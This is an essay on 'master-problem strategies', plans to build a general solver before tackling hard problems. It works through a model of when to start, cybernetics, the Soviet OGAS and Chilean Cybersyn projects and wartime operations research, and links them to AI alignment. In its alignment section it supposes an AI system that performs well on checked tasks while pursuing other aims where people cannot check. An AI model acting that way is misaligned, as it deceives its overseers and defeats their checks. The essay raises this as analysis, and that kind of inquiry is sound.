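# Deferring hard problems to a future general solver: the track record, and what it means for AI alignment

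## The argument for building a general solver first, and how to score its record

A master-problem strategy is a plan to develop one general capability first and leave named hard problems until that capability can solve them. The capability, which may be a method, a machine or an AI system, is the general solver, and the problems that wait for it are the downstream problems. Researchers have followed such plans since the 1940s in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), operations research (mathematical advice on decisions, first military and later civil), the General Problem Solver (a 1957 AI program), expert systems built from specialists' rules, and today's general AI models. In the latest version, some developers plan to have AI systems do the research that would make still more capable systems act as people intend.

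Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, pitched investors a two-step business plan in 2010. He recalled it in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The first step meant building artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. "Everything else" meant above all the big questions of science and medicine. Hassabis had found too many of those to tackle in one lifetime, and concluded that he should build a tool to speed up the experts in every field.

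(In mathematical optimisation, "master problem" has an unrelated technical meaning. Benders decomposition, a method from 1962, splits a very large problem in two, solves a master problem over some of the variables, and uses the remaining subproblem to correct it, round after round. There the subproblem shapes the master problem from the start. In a master-problem strategy the downstream problems wait.)

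### The argument, step by step

Suppose a family finds a trunk of old letters in a language none of them reads. They could work through the letters one at a time with a dictionary, or the daughter could learn the language first and leave the letters until then. The argument for learning the language first is as follows.

1. Several hard problems matter, and each is slow to solve by present means. (Every letter takes weeks with a dictionary.)
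2. One general capability would make all of them much easier. (Someone who knows the language reads a letter in minutes.)
3. Work on that capability can deliver it within an acceptable time. (A few years of evening classes will do.)
4. Effort is limited, and an hour spent on the capability does more for the problems than an hour spent on them directly. (An evening of grammar is worth more than an evening on half a page.)
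5. Little is lost if the problems go without attention in the meantime. (The letters will keep.)

Therefore the daughter should study now and leave the letters alone.

The argument has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. The weak form is that better tools will help later, which requires only the first two premises and a solver that eventually arrives. This is nearly always true, but it doesn't commit anyone to a course of action. The family could accept it and still spend Sundays on the letters. The strong form adds that the problems can therefore be left alone now, which requires all five premises. A demonstration that the tool is powerful supports premise 2 but is no evidence for premise 5.

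There is also no rule that the general problem should always come first. George Pólya, in *How to Solve It*, described an "inventor's paradox", that the more ambitious problem can be the easier one. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one is tedious, while the formula n(n+1)/2 gives that sum and every other sum like it. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik gave the opposite advice in 1982: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step" (quoted in the appendices of the machine-learning paper *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, 2024). Someone who needs predictions for ten known cases can aim at those ten, and may lack the data to find a rule for all possible cases. Pólya and Vapnik are both right about their own examples, because the effort and data that a general solution requires vary from case to case. Premises 3 and 4 deal with those requirements.

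### Five conditions for leaving a problem to the solver

Whether deferral works for a given downstream problem depends on five conditions. The letters show how each can fail.

1. **The solver arrives in time.** One letter concerns a claim to a house, and the claim lapses before the daughter finishes her course.
2. **It covers the problem.** Half the letters turn out to be in a different language.
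3. **People can give it the problem and check its answers.** The handwriting is illegible in places, and nobody in the family can tell a good translation from a fluent guess.
4. **People can trust it.** A letter bears on who inherits what, and the only person able to read it stands to gain.
5. **Waiting does no irreversible harm.** The trunk sits in a damp cellar, and the aunt who could have identified the people in the letters dies.

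The second condition is easier to overlook than the first. The essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* examines which other problems would become tractable if programs could perfectly solve a standard task, such as sorting inputs into categories. It concludes that perfect solutions would not obviously help even with closely related problems, so a solver that is general across one class of problems may not solve those just outside it.

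The third condition depends on residual work, which is the work a downstream problem still needs once the solver exists. For the letters, that includes transcribing the handwriting, finding out who "the captain" was, checking the translation and doing something about the house. Residual work is light for a checkable problem, one where people can score a proposed answer reliably and easily. A sudoku is checkable, but advice on mending a family quarrel is not, at least until it is too late to take different advice.

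Alignment is the downstream problem with the most at stake. Here it means making an AI system reliably act on the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a common definition covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have. So current research mostly works with a narrower aim, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a looser conception, on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it.

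The choice of definition affects the score. On the loose reading, every more dependable model is an advance in alignment, so leaving alignment to the general solver succeeds almost by definition. The stricter reading leaves the question open, because a system could do well on every task that people can check and still pursue something else where they cannot. On this reading the fourth condition is also circular, because a plan to have AI solve alignment needs the trustworthy AI it is meant to produce. Most of the recent argument is about how far developers can get around this.

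### A simple model of waiting

Leaving aside trust and coverage, we can treat the choice as only a question of when to start. A group of astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out an answer for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They then asked whether a researcher with a fixed budget, who buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done, should buy it now or wait.

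Let W be the length of the job in months on today's computer. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a computer 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job ends at month

s + W·2^(−s/18).

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and, at the outset, shortens the second by W × (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting therefore saves time only if that reduction is more than a month, which requires W to exceed 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Above that threshold, the best wait is 26 × ln(W/26) months, and the job ends at month 26 × (1 + ln(W/26)).

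| Job on today's computer (months) | Best wait | Ends at month | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 41 | 12 | 38 | 3 |
| 60 | 22 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 | 40 | 66 | 54 |

The gains are small near the threshold, where waiting a year saves three months, and large for very long jobs. By the formula, the best time to start is when the job has shrunk to 26 months of computing, whatever its original size. After that, further delay adds more time than it saves. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, derived the same threshold, 2.17 years, by modelling a race between a group that starts at once and a rival that waits for a faster machine. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, did a similar calculation for travellers to Barnard's Star, who may hesitate to leave because a later, faster ship would overtake them. For a given rate of growth, Kennedy found, one departure date minimises the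 time to arrival.

Now suppose that 40 of the 60 months are work that faster computers can't speed up, such as collecting samples or checking results in a laboratory. Gottbrath and colleagues did not treat this case, but it adds only one term, so the job ends at month s + 40 + 20·2^(−s/18). Better hardware shortens only the other 20 months, which is below the threshold, so the researcher should start at once and finish at month 60. Waiting 22 months, which was the right choice when hardware could speed up all 60 months of work, would delay the end to month 70.

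If the slow work can come before the computing, the researcher can collect samples for 40 months, buy a computer only then, and do the remaining 20 months of calculation in a little over four. The 60-month job then takes about 44 months, less than under any plan considered so far. This supports starting the residual work early and deferring only the part that the solver will accelerate, rather than the whole problem.

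### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is uncertainty about when, or whether, the improvement will arrive. Frenkel remarks that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Suppose the researcher with the 60-month job waits the recommended 22 months, but speeds turn out to double only every 36 months. The job ends at month 61, slightly later than if the researcher had started immediately. If progress stops altogether, it ends at month 82. A general solver that does not exist yet also lacks the decades of steady improvement that computers had behind them in 1999.

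AI developers face the same choice when they train large models, and in their case the theory has been compared with some data. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that training runs would probably stay under 14 to 15 months, because a longer run would lose to one that started later with better hardware and algorithms. Their research group, Epoch AI, has since lowered the figure to 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The calculation is similar to the astronomers'. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money, the longest sensible run is 12/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) months, which is 8.6.

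*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an analysis from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested whether developers decide this way by comparing the 2022 model with 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which is within all but the tightest of the model's limits. But the runs did not fit the reasoning behind those limits well. On average they used chips two and a half years out of date, at roughly double the cost per calculation, and there was no sign of the supposed trade-off between a longer run and better hardware. Researchers who replied to questions also said that hardware improves in jumps too unpredictable to plan around. So even in a field where progress is closely measured, people seem not to time their work by it. We should be at least as doubtful when someone cites a forecast of a solver's arrival as the reason to wait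 for it.

Deadlines are also missing, and they can favor either choice. If the researcher needs the 60-month result by month 50, the researcher can get it only by waiting. But if the deadline is unknown and a partial result has some value, the early starter has the advantage until about month 38, when the one who waited catches up in work completed.

The model also measures only the finishing date, leaving out harm done along the way and the chance to reduce it with a partial solution. Nor does it allow the researcher to start on the old machine and move the unfinished work to a new one. If that were possible and cost nothing, starting at once would never finish later than waiting. The case for delay depends entirely on the fixed budget, which the researcher can spend only once. For a master-problem strategy, the corresponding question is whether early work on the downstream problem takes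 people and money away from the solver.

The calculation is harder for research, because early work may also be aimed at the wrong target. In a 2014 essay on when to work on risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord gave "nearsightedness" as the main reason to wait, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers will have better tools. But changing course, training people and attracting others to the work are all more valuable the sooner they happen. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, so extra effort later cannot shorten it, though Ord was least sure about this factor. These stages play the same role as the 40 fixed months described earlier.

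Ord's advice was to build general resources first and leave most of the specific research for later decades, which is a mild master-problem strategy. It assumed some 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, based on a survey in which experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The case for delay is weaker if the wait is shorter. Ord also credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early work, which is to hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected. In that case, few people would have worked on the problem by then, so each piece of early work would count for more.

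### How to score a programme

Arguments about timing can only partly settle whether to build a general solver first. Several general solvers have had decades to produce results, and the same questions apply to each.

1. **Was it really a case of the strategy?** Someone must have named the downstream problems and proposed to leave them, or most of the work on them, until the solver was ready. Hoping that a new tool will be useful is not enough.
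2. **What did its leaders promise?** Wording and dates matter here, and so does the difference between a founder's forecast and a journalist's version of it.
3. **Did the capability arrive?** A solver can arrive late, or arrive in a narrower form than its builders announced.
4. **Did anyone solve the downstream problem?** If so, was it with that capability or by other means, and how long after the promised date?

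The first two questions apply to successes as well as failures. If nobody had named a problem before the solver existed, solving it supports only the weak form of the argument, that the solver is useful. Likewise, an unsolved problem counts as a failure only if the programme's leaders had offered to solve it. The last question distinguishes problems that the general solver solved from problems that specialists solved with their own methods before the solver was ready. In the second case, the people who declined to wait were right.

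This record can support only modest conclusions. It contains a handful of programmes over about eighty years, too few for a meaningful success rate. The programmes are also not independent trials, because the builders of each knew the earlier attempts and often designed their own to correct them. Expert systems, for instance, were partly a reaction to the General Problem Solver. Selection also biases the record in both directions. Historians and critics return to the biggest disappointments, while a general tool that works soon becomes ordinary equipment, and hardly anyone writes about its early days as a gamble that paid off. That probably makes the strategy look worse than it is. But small programmes that came to nothing left few traces, which makes the strategy look better.

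Verdicts also depend on the date of scoring. DeepMind's first game-playing system went months without winning a single point at the video game Pong. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had wondered at the time whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. An assessor who gave a final verdict then would have recorded a failure. But without a scoring date, an assessor can excuse any programme by saying that its solver is still to come. The workable course is to score each promise at the date its makers set, and again as of December 2026, and to keep both results.

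## Cybernetics, 1943–1973: amplifying intelligence and steering economies

Cybernetics began as an attempt to explain control in machines and living things with one theory. In 1943 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines depends on feedback. Wiener, who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948).

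Feedback means using the result of one action to correct the next. Someone in a shower feels the water, compares it with the temperature they want, and turns the tap. A thermostat goes through the same three steps, and so does the body when it sweats or shivers.

The theory also explains how correction goes wrong. Suppose the water is 8 degrees too cold, and the bather each time turns the tap enough to correct the error they feel. If the bather feels each change immediately, one turn is enough. But if the pipe is so long that the bather always feels the water as it was one turn earlier, the error in degrees runs 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and so on. The water swings between too cold and too hot for as long as the bather keeps correcting it. The same kind of delay can make factory output swing when a planning office adjusts it using last quarter's figures.

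So a person who understood control in general might be able to help engineers, doctors and governments. Electronic computers made the prospect more concrete. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener described the fast computing machine as in principle "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control. It could take readings from thermometers or photoelectric cells and act through motors.

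### Ashby's case for amplifying intelligence

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made the fullest argument for a cybernetic general solver in the last chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He wanted to know how a doctor could restore a sick brain to normal function. He noticed that an economist trying to prevent a slump faces a similar problem, since both must regulate something at least as complicated as they are.

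Ashby started from the idea that solving a problem means picking the right item from a set. Someone filling in a crossword picks one arrangement of letters out of all the possible ones, and a child naming an object picks one word out of all the words it knows. Ashby found it hard to think of any problem that did not come down to this, and he suggested that intellectual power may be equivalent to the power of "appropriate selection".

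Selection can happen in stages, with different people or machines doing each part. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, where a bit is a choice between two equal halves. One person can supply a few of those bits and something else the rest. A small selection by a person can therefore set off a much larger one, much as a crane driver lifts a locomotive by pushing a lever. All the power comes from the crane's engine. Ashby joked that the simplest amplifier is a small boy whose father does the heavy lifting. But people on the quayside are right to treat the crane as an amplifier, because they couldn't lift the locomotive without it.

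Ashby gave the example of keeping a water bath at a steady temperature. Someone doing this by hand may have to correct it up or down 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the maker gets about 36 bits of regulation a year for each bit put in. Part of the gain comes from information the thermostat gets directly from the bath rather than from its maker. Ashby thought evolution used the same method. Genes cannot specify every response an adult animal will need, so they specify a brain that learns many of the responses from its surroundings.

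If genes can do it, people might do it deliberately. Ashby asked whether they could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with "the various ills that occur in society". He concluded that intellectual power could be amplified as physical power is. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good took the idea further with an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Ashby's proposal is a master-problem strategy in outline, with a general solver and a very large set of downstream problems. But he called these chapters somewhat speculative and set no date. He also didn't tell economists to stop work until the machine was ready, so he was committed only to the weak form of the argument, that better tools will help later.

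Ashby also anticipated an objection. Making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, so the plan seems to require people to solve the problem before they can tackle it. He answered that a regulator's capacity can exceed that of the regulator that made it. That seems right, and the thermostat is an example. The builders therefore need not be able to do the machine's job. Whether they could recognise a machine that does the job badly is a separate question, which depends on how the machine selects its answers.

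### The generator and the selector

Ashby sketched the machine in a paper of the same year, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". TIME's news report on the paper, *Intelligence Amplifier*, compared the machine to a bulldozer and quoted Ashby's observation that any random sequence, "if long enough, will contain all the answers". The task is then to recognise the answer when it turns up. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* summarises the scheme as two coupled systems, one that generates alternatives and one that selects among them. For a school that needs a timetable, the first system would generate possible timetables and the second would select among them.

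1. The staff state a criterion. No teacher and no class may be in two rooms at once.
2. The generator produces a timetable, at random if need be.
3. The selector checks it for clashes.
4. If there is a clash, the selector signals the generator to produce another.
5. When a timetable has no clashes, the machine stops.

Nobody at the school has to know the answer beforehand, or even the range of possible answers. Krippendorff makes the same point with chess. A program that contains only its programmer's list of good moves can play no better than the programmer, but one that works out more alternatives and remembers which succeeded can come to play better. People contribute their intelligence to the process by building the machine and choosing the criterion, which has to come from outside.

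Ashby partly answered the worry that blind generation takes too long. He imagined searching the visible universe for one particular atom out of about 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries with too many digits to fit across a page. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the target would take just over four minutes. But this only works if something can answer that question before anyone has found the atom.

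Often there is no way to shorten the search, but many real problems can be split into parts. Ashby considered a machine with 50 inputs of 25 settings each, which makes about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, and each part can be tested separately, 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials are enough. A school timetable is only partly separable, because moving one lesson affects a few others but not most of the week.

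The criterion is harder to deal with. The school's machine will accept a timetable that puts every mathematics lesson on Friday afternoon unless the criterion rules it out. Similarly, if a government asks for an economic plan that keeps unemployment below 3 per cent, a plan to draft everyone without a job into the army would pass. The government can rule out such plans, but only the ones it thinks of. Worse, the selector needs a way to score a plan before anybody carries it out. Clashes in a timetable can be checked on paper, but the effects of an economic plan take years to appear, so economic planning is a checkable problem only if someone already has a reliable model of the economy.

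Ashby noted in his journal (W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive) that "briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself". The water bath avoids this problem because its 36,500 corrections are all of one kind, so one short instruction covers them. Governments face fewer repeated problems. Ashby also didn't expect one machine to handle everything, at least at times. One of his aphorisms in the Cybernetics Society's collection reads, "Is there a general intelligence? A universal weapon is as likely." Much of the collection treats intelligence as a fit to a particular environment, so the same behavior can be wise in one place and foolish in another. That leaves open how wide a range of problems any amplifier could handle.

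### The law of requisite variety

Amplification is a way to get more control. Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, sets a minimum on how much is needed. Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities, usually in bits, so that 64 possibilities make 6 bits and 8 make 3. Let V_D be the variety of the disturbances, V_R the variety of the regulator's responses, and V_O the variety of the outcomes. Then

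V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

Suppose the weather can cool a room by any amount from 0 to 6.3 degrees, in steps of a tenth. That makes 64 possible disturbances, or 6 bits. The heater has eight settings, or 3 bits, which add back 0, 0.8, 1.6 and so on up to 5.6 degrees. If the thermostat always chooses the best setting, the room stays between 0 and 0.7 degrees below target. That leaves eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, which is the 6 bits of disturbance minus the heater's 3.

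A better thermostat could not reduce the number of final temperatures below eight with only eight heater settings. At any one setting, different amounts of cooling leave the room at different temperatures, so each setting can bring at most one of the 64 disturbances to a given final temperature. Eight settings can bring at most eight disturbances to that temperature, so the 64 disturbances must lead to at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 final temperatures. To cut that to four, the heater needs 16 settings, and to hold one exact temperature it needs 64.

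The proof assumes that different disturbances have different effects when the regulator's response stays the same. Ashby relaxed this assumption. If the walls are thick enough that every four levels of cold have the same effect indoors, the building absorbs 2 bits, and the minimum falls to 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 bit. Otherwise the limit holds. Ashby pointed out that no new circuit or material could overturn it, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online appraisal of his work, calls it "a very simple theorem" with profound consequences.

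Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different outcomes can occur, not how good each one is. Few people mind a room that is half a degree too cool, and Ashby allowed for this by defining successful regulation as keeping the outcome within an acceptable set.

A ministry that wants to steer an economy has far fewer responses than the economy has disturbances. Ashby concluded that if a regulator's capacity is fixed, so is the most it can control, however it is reorganised internally. An economist may therefore have to choose which troubles to work on. But the ministry can also accept a wider range of outcomes or increase its own capacity. It may also find that the disturbances are less varied than they look. If orders at each of 100 factories can rise or fall independently, the ministry faces 100 bits of disturbance, but if all 100 follow the harvest, it faces only one bit and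 needs just two well-chosen responses. If the factories hardly affect one another, the ministry can leave most troubles to the people who run each factory.

### Wiener's objection

Wiener's friends, among them the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, had urged him to turn to social and economic problems because these were the most urgent. Wiener agreed that they were urgent, but he explained in *Cybernetics* why he did not expect the new methods to do society much good soon.

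Wiener's main reason was that a statistical method needs long runs of figures from a period in which conditions stay much the same, and societies rarely provide them. He wrote that there was no great use in lumping together the economics of steel before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap to mass-produce. The older figures make the series longer but add little evidence about the industry as it is now. He concluded that the human sciences are "very poor testing-grounds for a new mathematical technique". He also thought that social scientists are too close to what they study, and liable to change it by studying it.

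The objection is strong against predicting an economy years ahead but weaker against simple feedback. A bather who gets a prompt reading of the temperature and knows roughly which way to turn the tap can adjust a shower without a theory of plumbing. Similarly, an official could learn from daily figures that a factory is running out of coal, and send some, without a long run of statistics. Better control than that seems to require some sort of model. Ashby and Roger Conant argued in a 1970 theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

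### OGAS: a network for the Soviet economy

By the early 1960s, Soviet officials were encouraging cybernetics. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, mathematicians, economists, linguists and others published a collection of papers called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just in time for a Communist Party congress. Two years earlier Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one system for managing the economy. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, never supported the project.

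Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. Soviet planners set output targets and allocated supplies for the whole country, largely on paper. Glushkov estimated that with these methods, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980. In Ashby's terms, the economy's variety was growing faster than that of its regulator. Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national automated system for collecting and processing economic information. He recalled warning the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that it would be harder than the space and atomic programmes put together.

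The design had three levels (Peters 2016, *How Not to Network a Nation*). Existing telephone lines would link one centre in Moscow with up to 200 centres in large cities, and those with up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces. Moscow would decide who could use the network, but authorised users could reach one another directly. Even so, the Times Higher Education review of the book calls the structure "rigidly directed" and almost the opposite of the flexible networks that American engineers were then developing.

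Liberal economists were among the project's critics. They wanted to change prices and incentives, and feared that OGAS would preserve central planning in a more efficient form. They had a point about the work OGAS would leave undone. A factory manager whose bonus depended on meeting the plan had good reason to understate what the factory could produce, and sending that figure to Moscow faster would not make it more accurate.

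The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, decided on the plan on 1 October 1970, while Kosygin and the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were both away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something simpler, and praised a poultry farm near Minsk where computers controlled lights and music to make the hens lay more. Peters traces the resistance to the finance ministry's rivalry with the Central Statistical Administration, which was to control the network. The Politburo approved computer systems for individual ministries and factories, but not the unified network the plan depended on.

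Ministries then built many separate systems, often incompatible with one another. Glushkov kept arguing for the full project until his death in 1982. *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies" that debated and revised them. The cyberneticians had hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined" (Gerovitch, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia*). The departments understood that better information about who was wasting what would have moved power from some of them to others.

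### Cybersyn: telex machines and a strike

Chile had far fewer computers than the Soviet Union but got further in two years. Salvador Allende, a socialist who took office in November 1970, was nationalising large parts of industry by constitutional means. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, wanted a better way to manage the new state firms and invited the British consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer had come from operations research in the steel industry, and his theory of management built on Ashby's ideas. (American departments were also trying to steer by calculation, and were adopting systems analysis in the same period.) Beer reached Santiago on 4 November 1971 and met Allende eight days later, according to an article on the project in Cabinet (2012).

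*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina 2006) is the main history of Project Cybersyn, which followed. The team had a mainframe computer and a supply of telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire, and had to build four things with them.

- **A communications network.** Factories would send production figures by telex to Santiago every day, where older methods took months.
- **A statistical filter, Cyberstride.** The program would compare each new figure with recent ones and flag those that looked out of line.
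- **A simulator, CHECO.** Officials would use a model of the Chilean economy to try out policies before adopting them.
- **An operations room.** Decision-makers would sit among screens showing the state of industry and discuss what to do.

The filter is closest to Ashby's theory. A factory might report its output, its stock of raw material and the share of workers absent. For each series, Cyberstride estimated whether a change was chance, a passing blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. If 100 factories send ten figures a day and one figure in a hundred is out of line, the filter reduces 1,000 numbers to ten. Beer wanted a warning to go first to the factory concerned, and to move up a level only if the factory had not fixed the problem within an agreed time. The factories would then absorb most of the variety themselves, and the ministry would not need a response to every problem.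 The law of requisite variety implies this kind of arrangement for loosely connected parts.

The network faced its biggest test in October 1972, before the rest of the system was ready. Truck owners went on strike against the government, shopkeepers and some professionals joined them, and food and fuel stopped reaching much of the country. Officials set up a command centre in the presidential palace. They used the telex machines to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and sent the trucks where they were needed. By Medina's account, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day.

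Beer later reported that a senior minister thought the government would have collapsed without these tools. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because loyal drivers and volunteers also kept goods moving, and the strike ended in early November after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet. The messages were also far more useful than the filter or the simulator. An ordinary telex network with a well-run central office would probably have worked as well, although Chile had such a network largely because of Cybersyn.

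By May 1973 about 27 per cent of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue, were in the system to some degree. The team had built a prototype of the operations room, but the government never ran industry from it. CHECO remained an experiment. It suffered from the lack of good, recent statistics that Wiener would have predicted, and the government based no policy on it. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, Allende died in the palace, and the new regime abandoned the project. The project was "never completely implemented", according to the MIT STS Program's description of *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina's later book on it.

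### Scoring the programmes

Neither OGAS nor Cybersyn was a pure case of deferral. Chile's government nationalised firms and controlled prices while Beer's team worked, rather than leaving those tasks to the computer. OGAS comes closer, since its supporters offered better calculation as an alternative to changing incentives, but the Soviet government also tried some of the economists' reforms from 1965.

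Neither country got the solver. We can learn little from the Soviet case about whether the technology would have worked, because nobody built the national network needed to test it. But OGAS needed ministries to hand over information and authority, so getting their consent was part of the work. I therefore don't think the Politburo's decision was just bad luck for an otherwise sound plan.

Cybersyn is different because the coup was not a response to any fault in the system. Political interruption explains the unfinished operations room and the firms still outside the network, but the simulator had technical problems well before September 1973. Even a finished Cybersyn would not have solved some of Chile's worst economic problems. Prices rose several-fold in 1973, and a system that tracked production in state factories could not control inflation or the loss of foreign credit. We don't know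 how it would have affected factory management.

Ashby set no deadline by which to judge his prediction. In 1973 no machine amplified intelligence in general, though programs could already search for answers in narrow fields. As of December 2026, AI systems solve problems that their builders can't, so he was right that a designer's ability doesn't limit what the machine can do. The ills of society, which he wanted such machines to address, remain unsolved.

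### What lasted

Cybernetics did best where the problem was already a control problem. Some fifteen years after his first book, Wiener wrote that its ideas had gone from "a pious hope" to a working technique in engineering, biology, medicine and sociology. His claim is strongest for engineering. Autopilots, chemical plants and anti-lock brakes all use feedback, and engineers can usually say what they want held steady, measure it many times a second, and test a controller before anyone depends on it. Cybernetics deserves only part of the credit, because telephone engineers had worked out much of the mathematics of feedback amplifiers by the 1930s.

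Beer's ideas about organisations have survived on a smaller scale. A 2014 study applied his model of a viable organisation to a sugarcane supply chain.

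## Operations research, 1940–1979: from convoys to public policy

Operations research began in the late 1930s, when scientists started to study how Britain's forces, then preparing for war, used the equipment they already had. The practice soon spread to the United States. The wartime scientists worked on particular military problems, such as the U-boat threat, without waiting for a general theory of decisions, so their work was not a master-problem strategy. But it succeeded often enough that people later expected the same methods to settle questions of public policy.

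*Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of that name, describes a typical success. British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, because a U-boat could dive about that far in the 50 seconds it usually had before the aircraft arrived. But in that time the U-boat also moved sideways in an unknown direction, so crews had to scatter the charges, which did little damage. The physicist E. J. Williams realised that crews could aim well only at boats that had dived late, and those were still near the surface. He recommended shallower settings and a tighter pattern, and a much larger share of attacks succeeded.

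### Why larger convoys were safer

The Admiralty believed that large convoys were dangerous. It preferred about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who directed its operational research, had his group check that belief against two years of records. According to figures on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships. Larger convoys, averaging 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. On average, a small convoy lost about 0.8 of a ship and a large one about 0.6.

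To sink ships, a U-boat had to find the convoy, get past the escorts, and hit its targets. Blackett's group found that a large convoy was about as hard to spot as a small one. The chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. A U-boat that got through sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small, because even a small convoy had more ships than one U-boat could attack.

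Suppose 80 merchant ships and 20 escorts have to cross the Atlantic. They can sail as four convoys, each with 20 merchant ships and five escorts, or all together. If 20 ships fill a rectangle of 2 miles by 3, 80 ships fill one of 4 miles by 6, which has four times the area but only twice the perimeter. The percentages and the number of sinkings per attack in this table are invented, but the relations between the columns are the ones Blackett's group found.

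| | Four convoys of 20 | One convoy of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter of each convoy | 10 miles | 20 miles |
| Escorts with each convoy | 5 | 20 |
| Perimeter per escort | 2 miles | 1 mile |
| Chance that a U-boat finds a given convoy | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it then gets past the escorts | 40% | 20% |
| Ships it sinks if it gets through | 2 | 2 |
| Expected losses among all 80 ships | 1.6 | 0.2 |

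Losses fall to an eighth. A factor of four comes from having one convoy to find rather than four, and a factor of two from the closer escorts.

The measured advantage was smaller. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis, compared 114 transatlantic convoys in 1942 and 1943. Convoys lost about one ship each on average, whether they had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69, so a ship in the largest group ran about a third of the risk. But convoys of every size averaged six or seven escorts, so the big ones had fewer escorts per mile of perimeter. The comparison therefore supports the first factor but hardly tests the second. On the perimeter argument alone, the big convoys should have lost somewhat more ships each. They lost only slightly more, though there were too few losses to be sure of the difference.

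Blackett based his recommendation on the records, and another analyst worked out the perimeter argument only afterwards. Before finalizing it, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in. After some weeks of argument, the Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

The answer held only for the tactics the Germans were using. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines an alternative that worried British analysts at the time but that the Germans never adopted. U-boats would stay outside the escorts and fire salvos at the whole convoy. Seen from the side, a convoy with four times as many ships has twice as many per mile, so a torpedo is twice as likely to hit one. In a simulation of one real battle, this tactic sank 1.81 ships per U-boat present, compared with 1.07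 in the actual attack.

Calculation could not settle some wartime questions. Blackett's group argued for using more heavy bombers against U-boats, but that meant taking them from the bombing of Germany. The proposal met service rivalries and moral disagreements, and something close to it happened only because the Americans insisted on how their own bombers were used. Even a good answer to an accepted problem could go unused. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defence that the Admiralty printed early in 1918 and then ignored.

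### Linear programming as a general method

In 1947 the US Air Force had a much larger planning problem than choosing the size of a convoy. It wanted a faster way to schedule training, supply and the deployment of units. George Dantzig, a mathematician at the Pentagon, worked on the problem. In an interview on PHPSimplex, a site about his method, he compared running the wartime Air Force to running a whole nation's economy.

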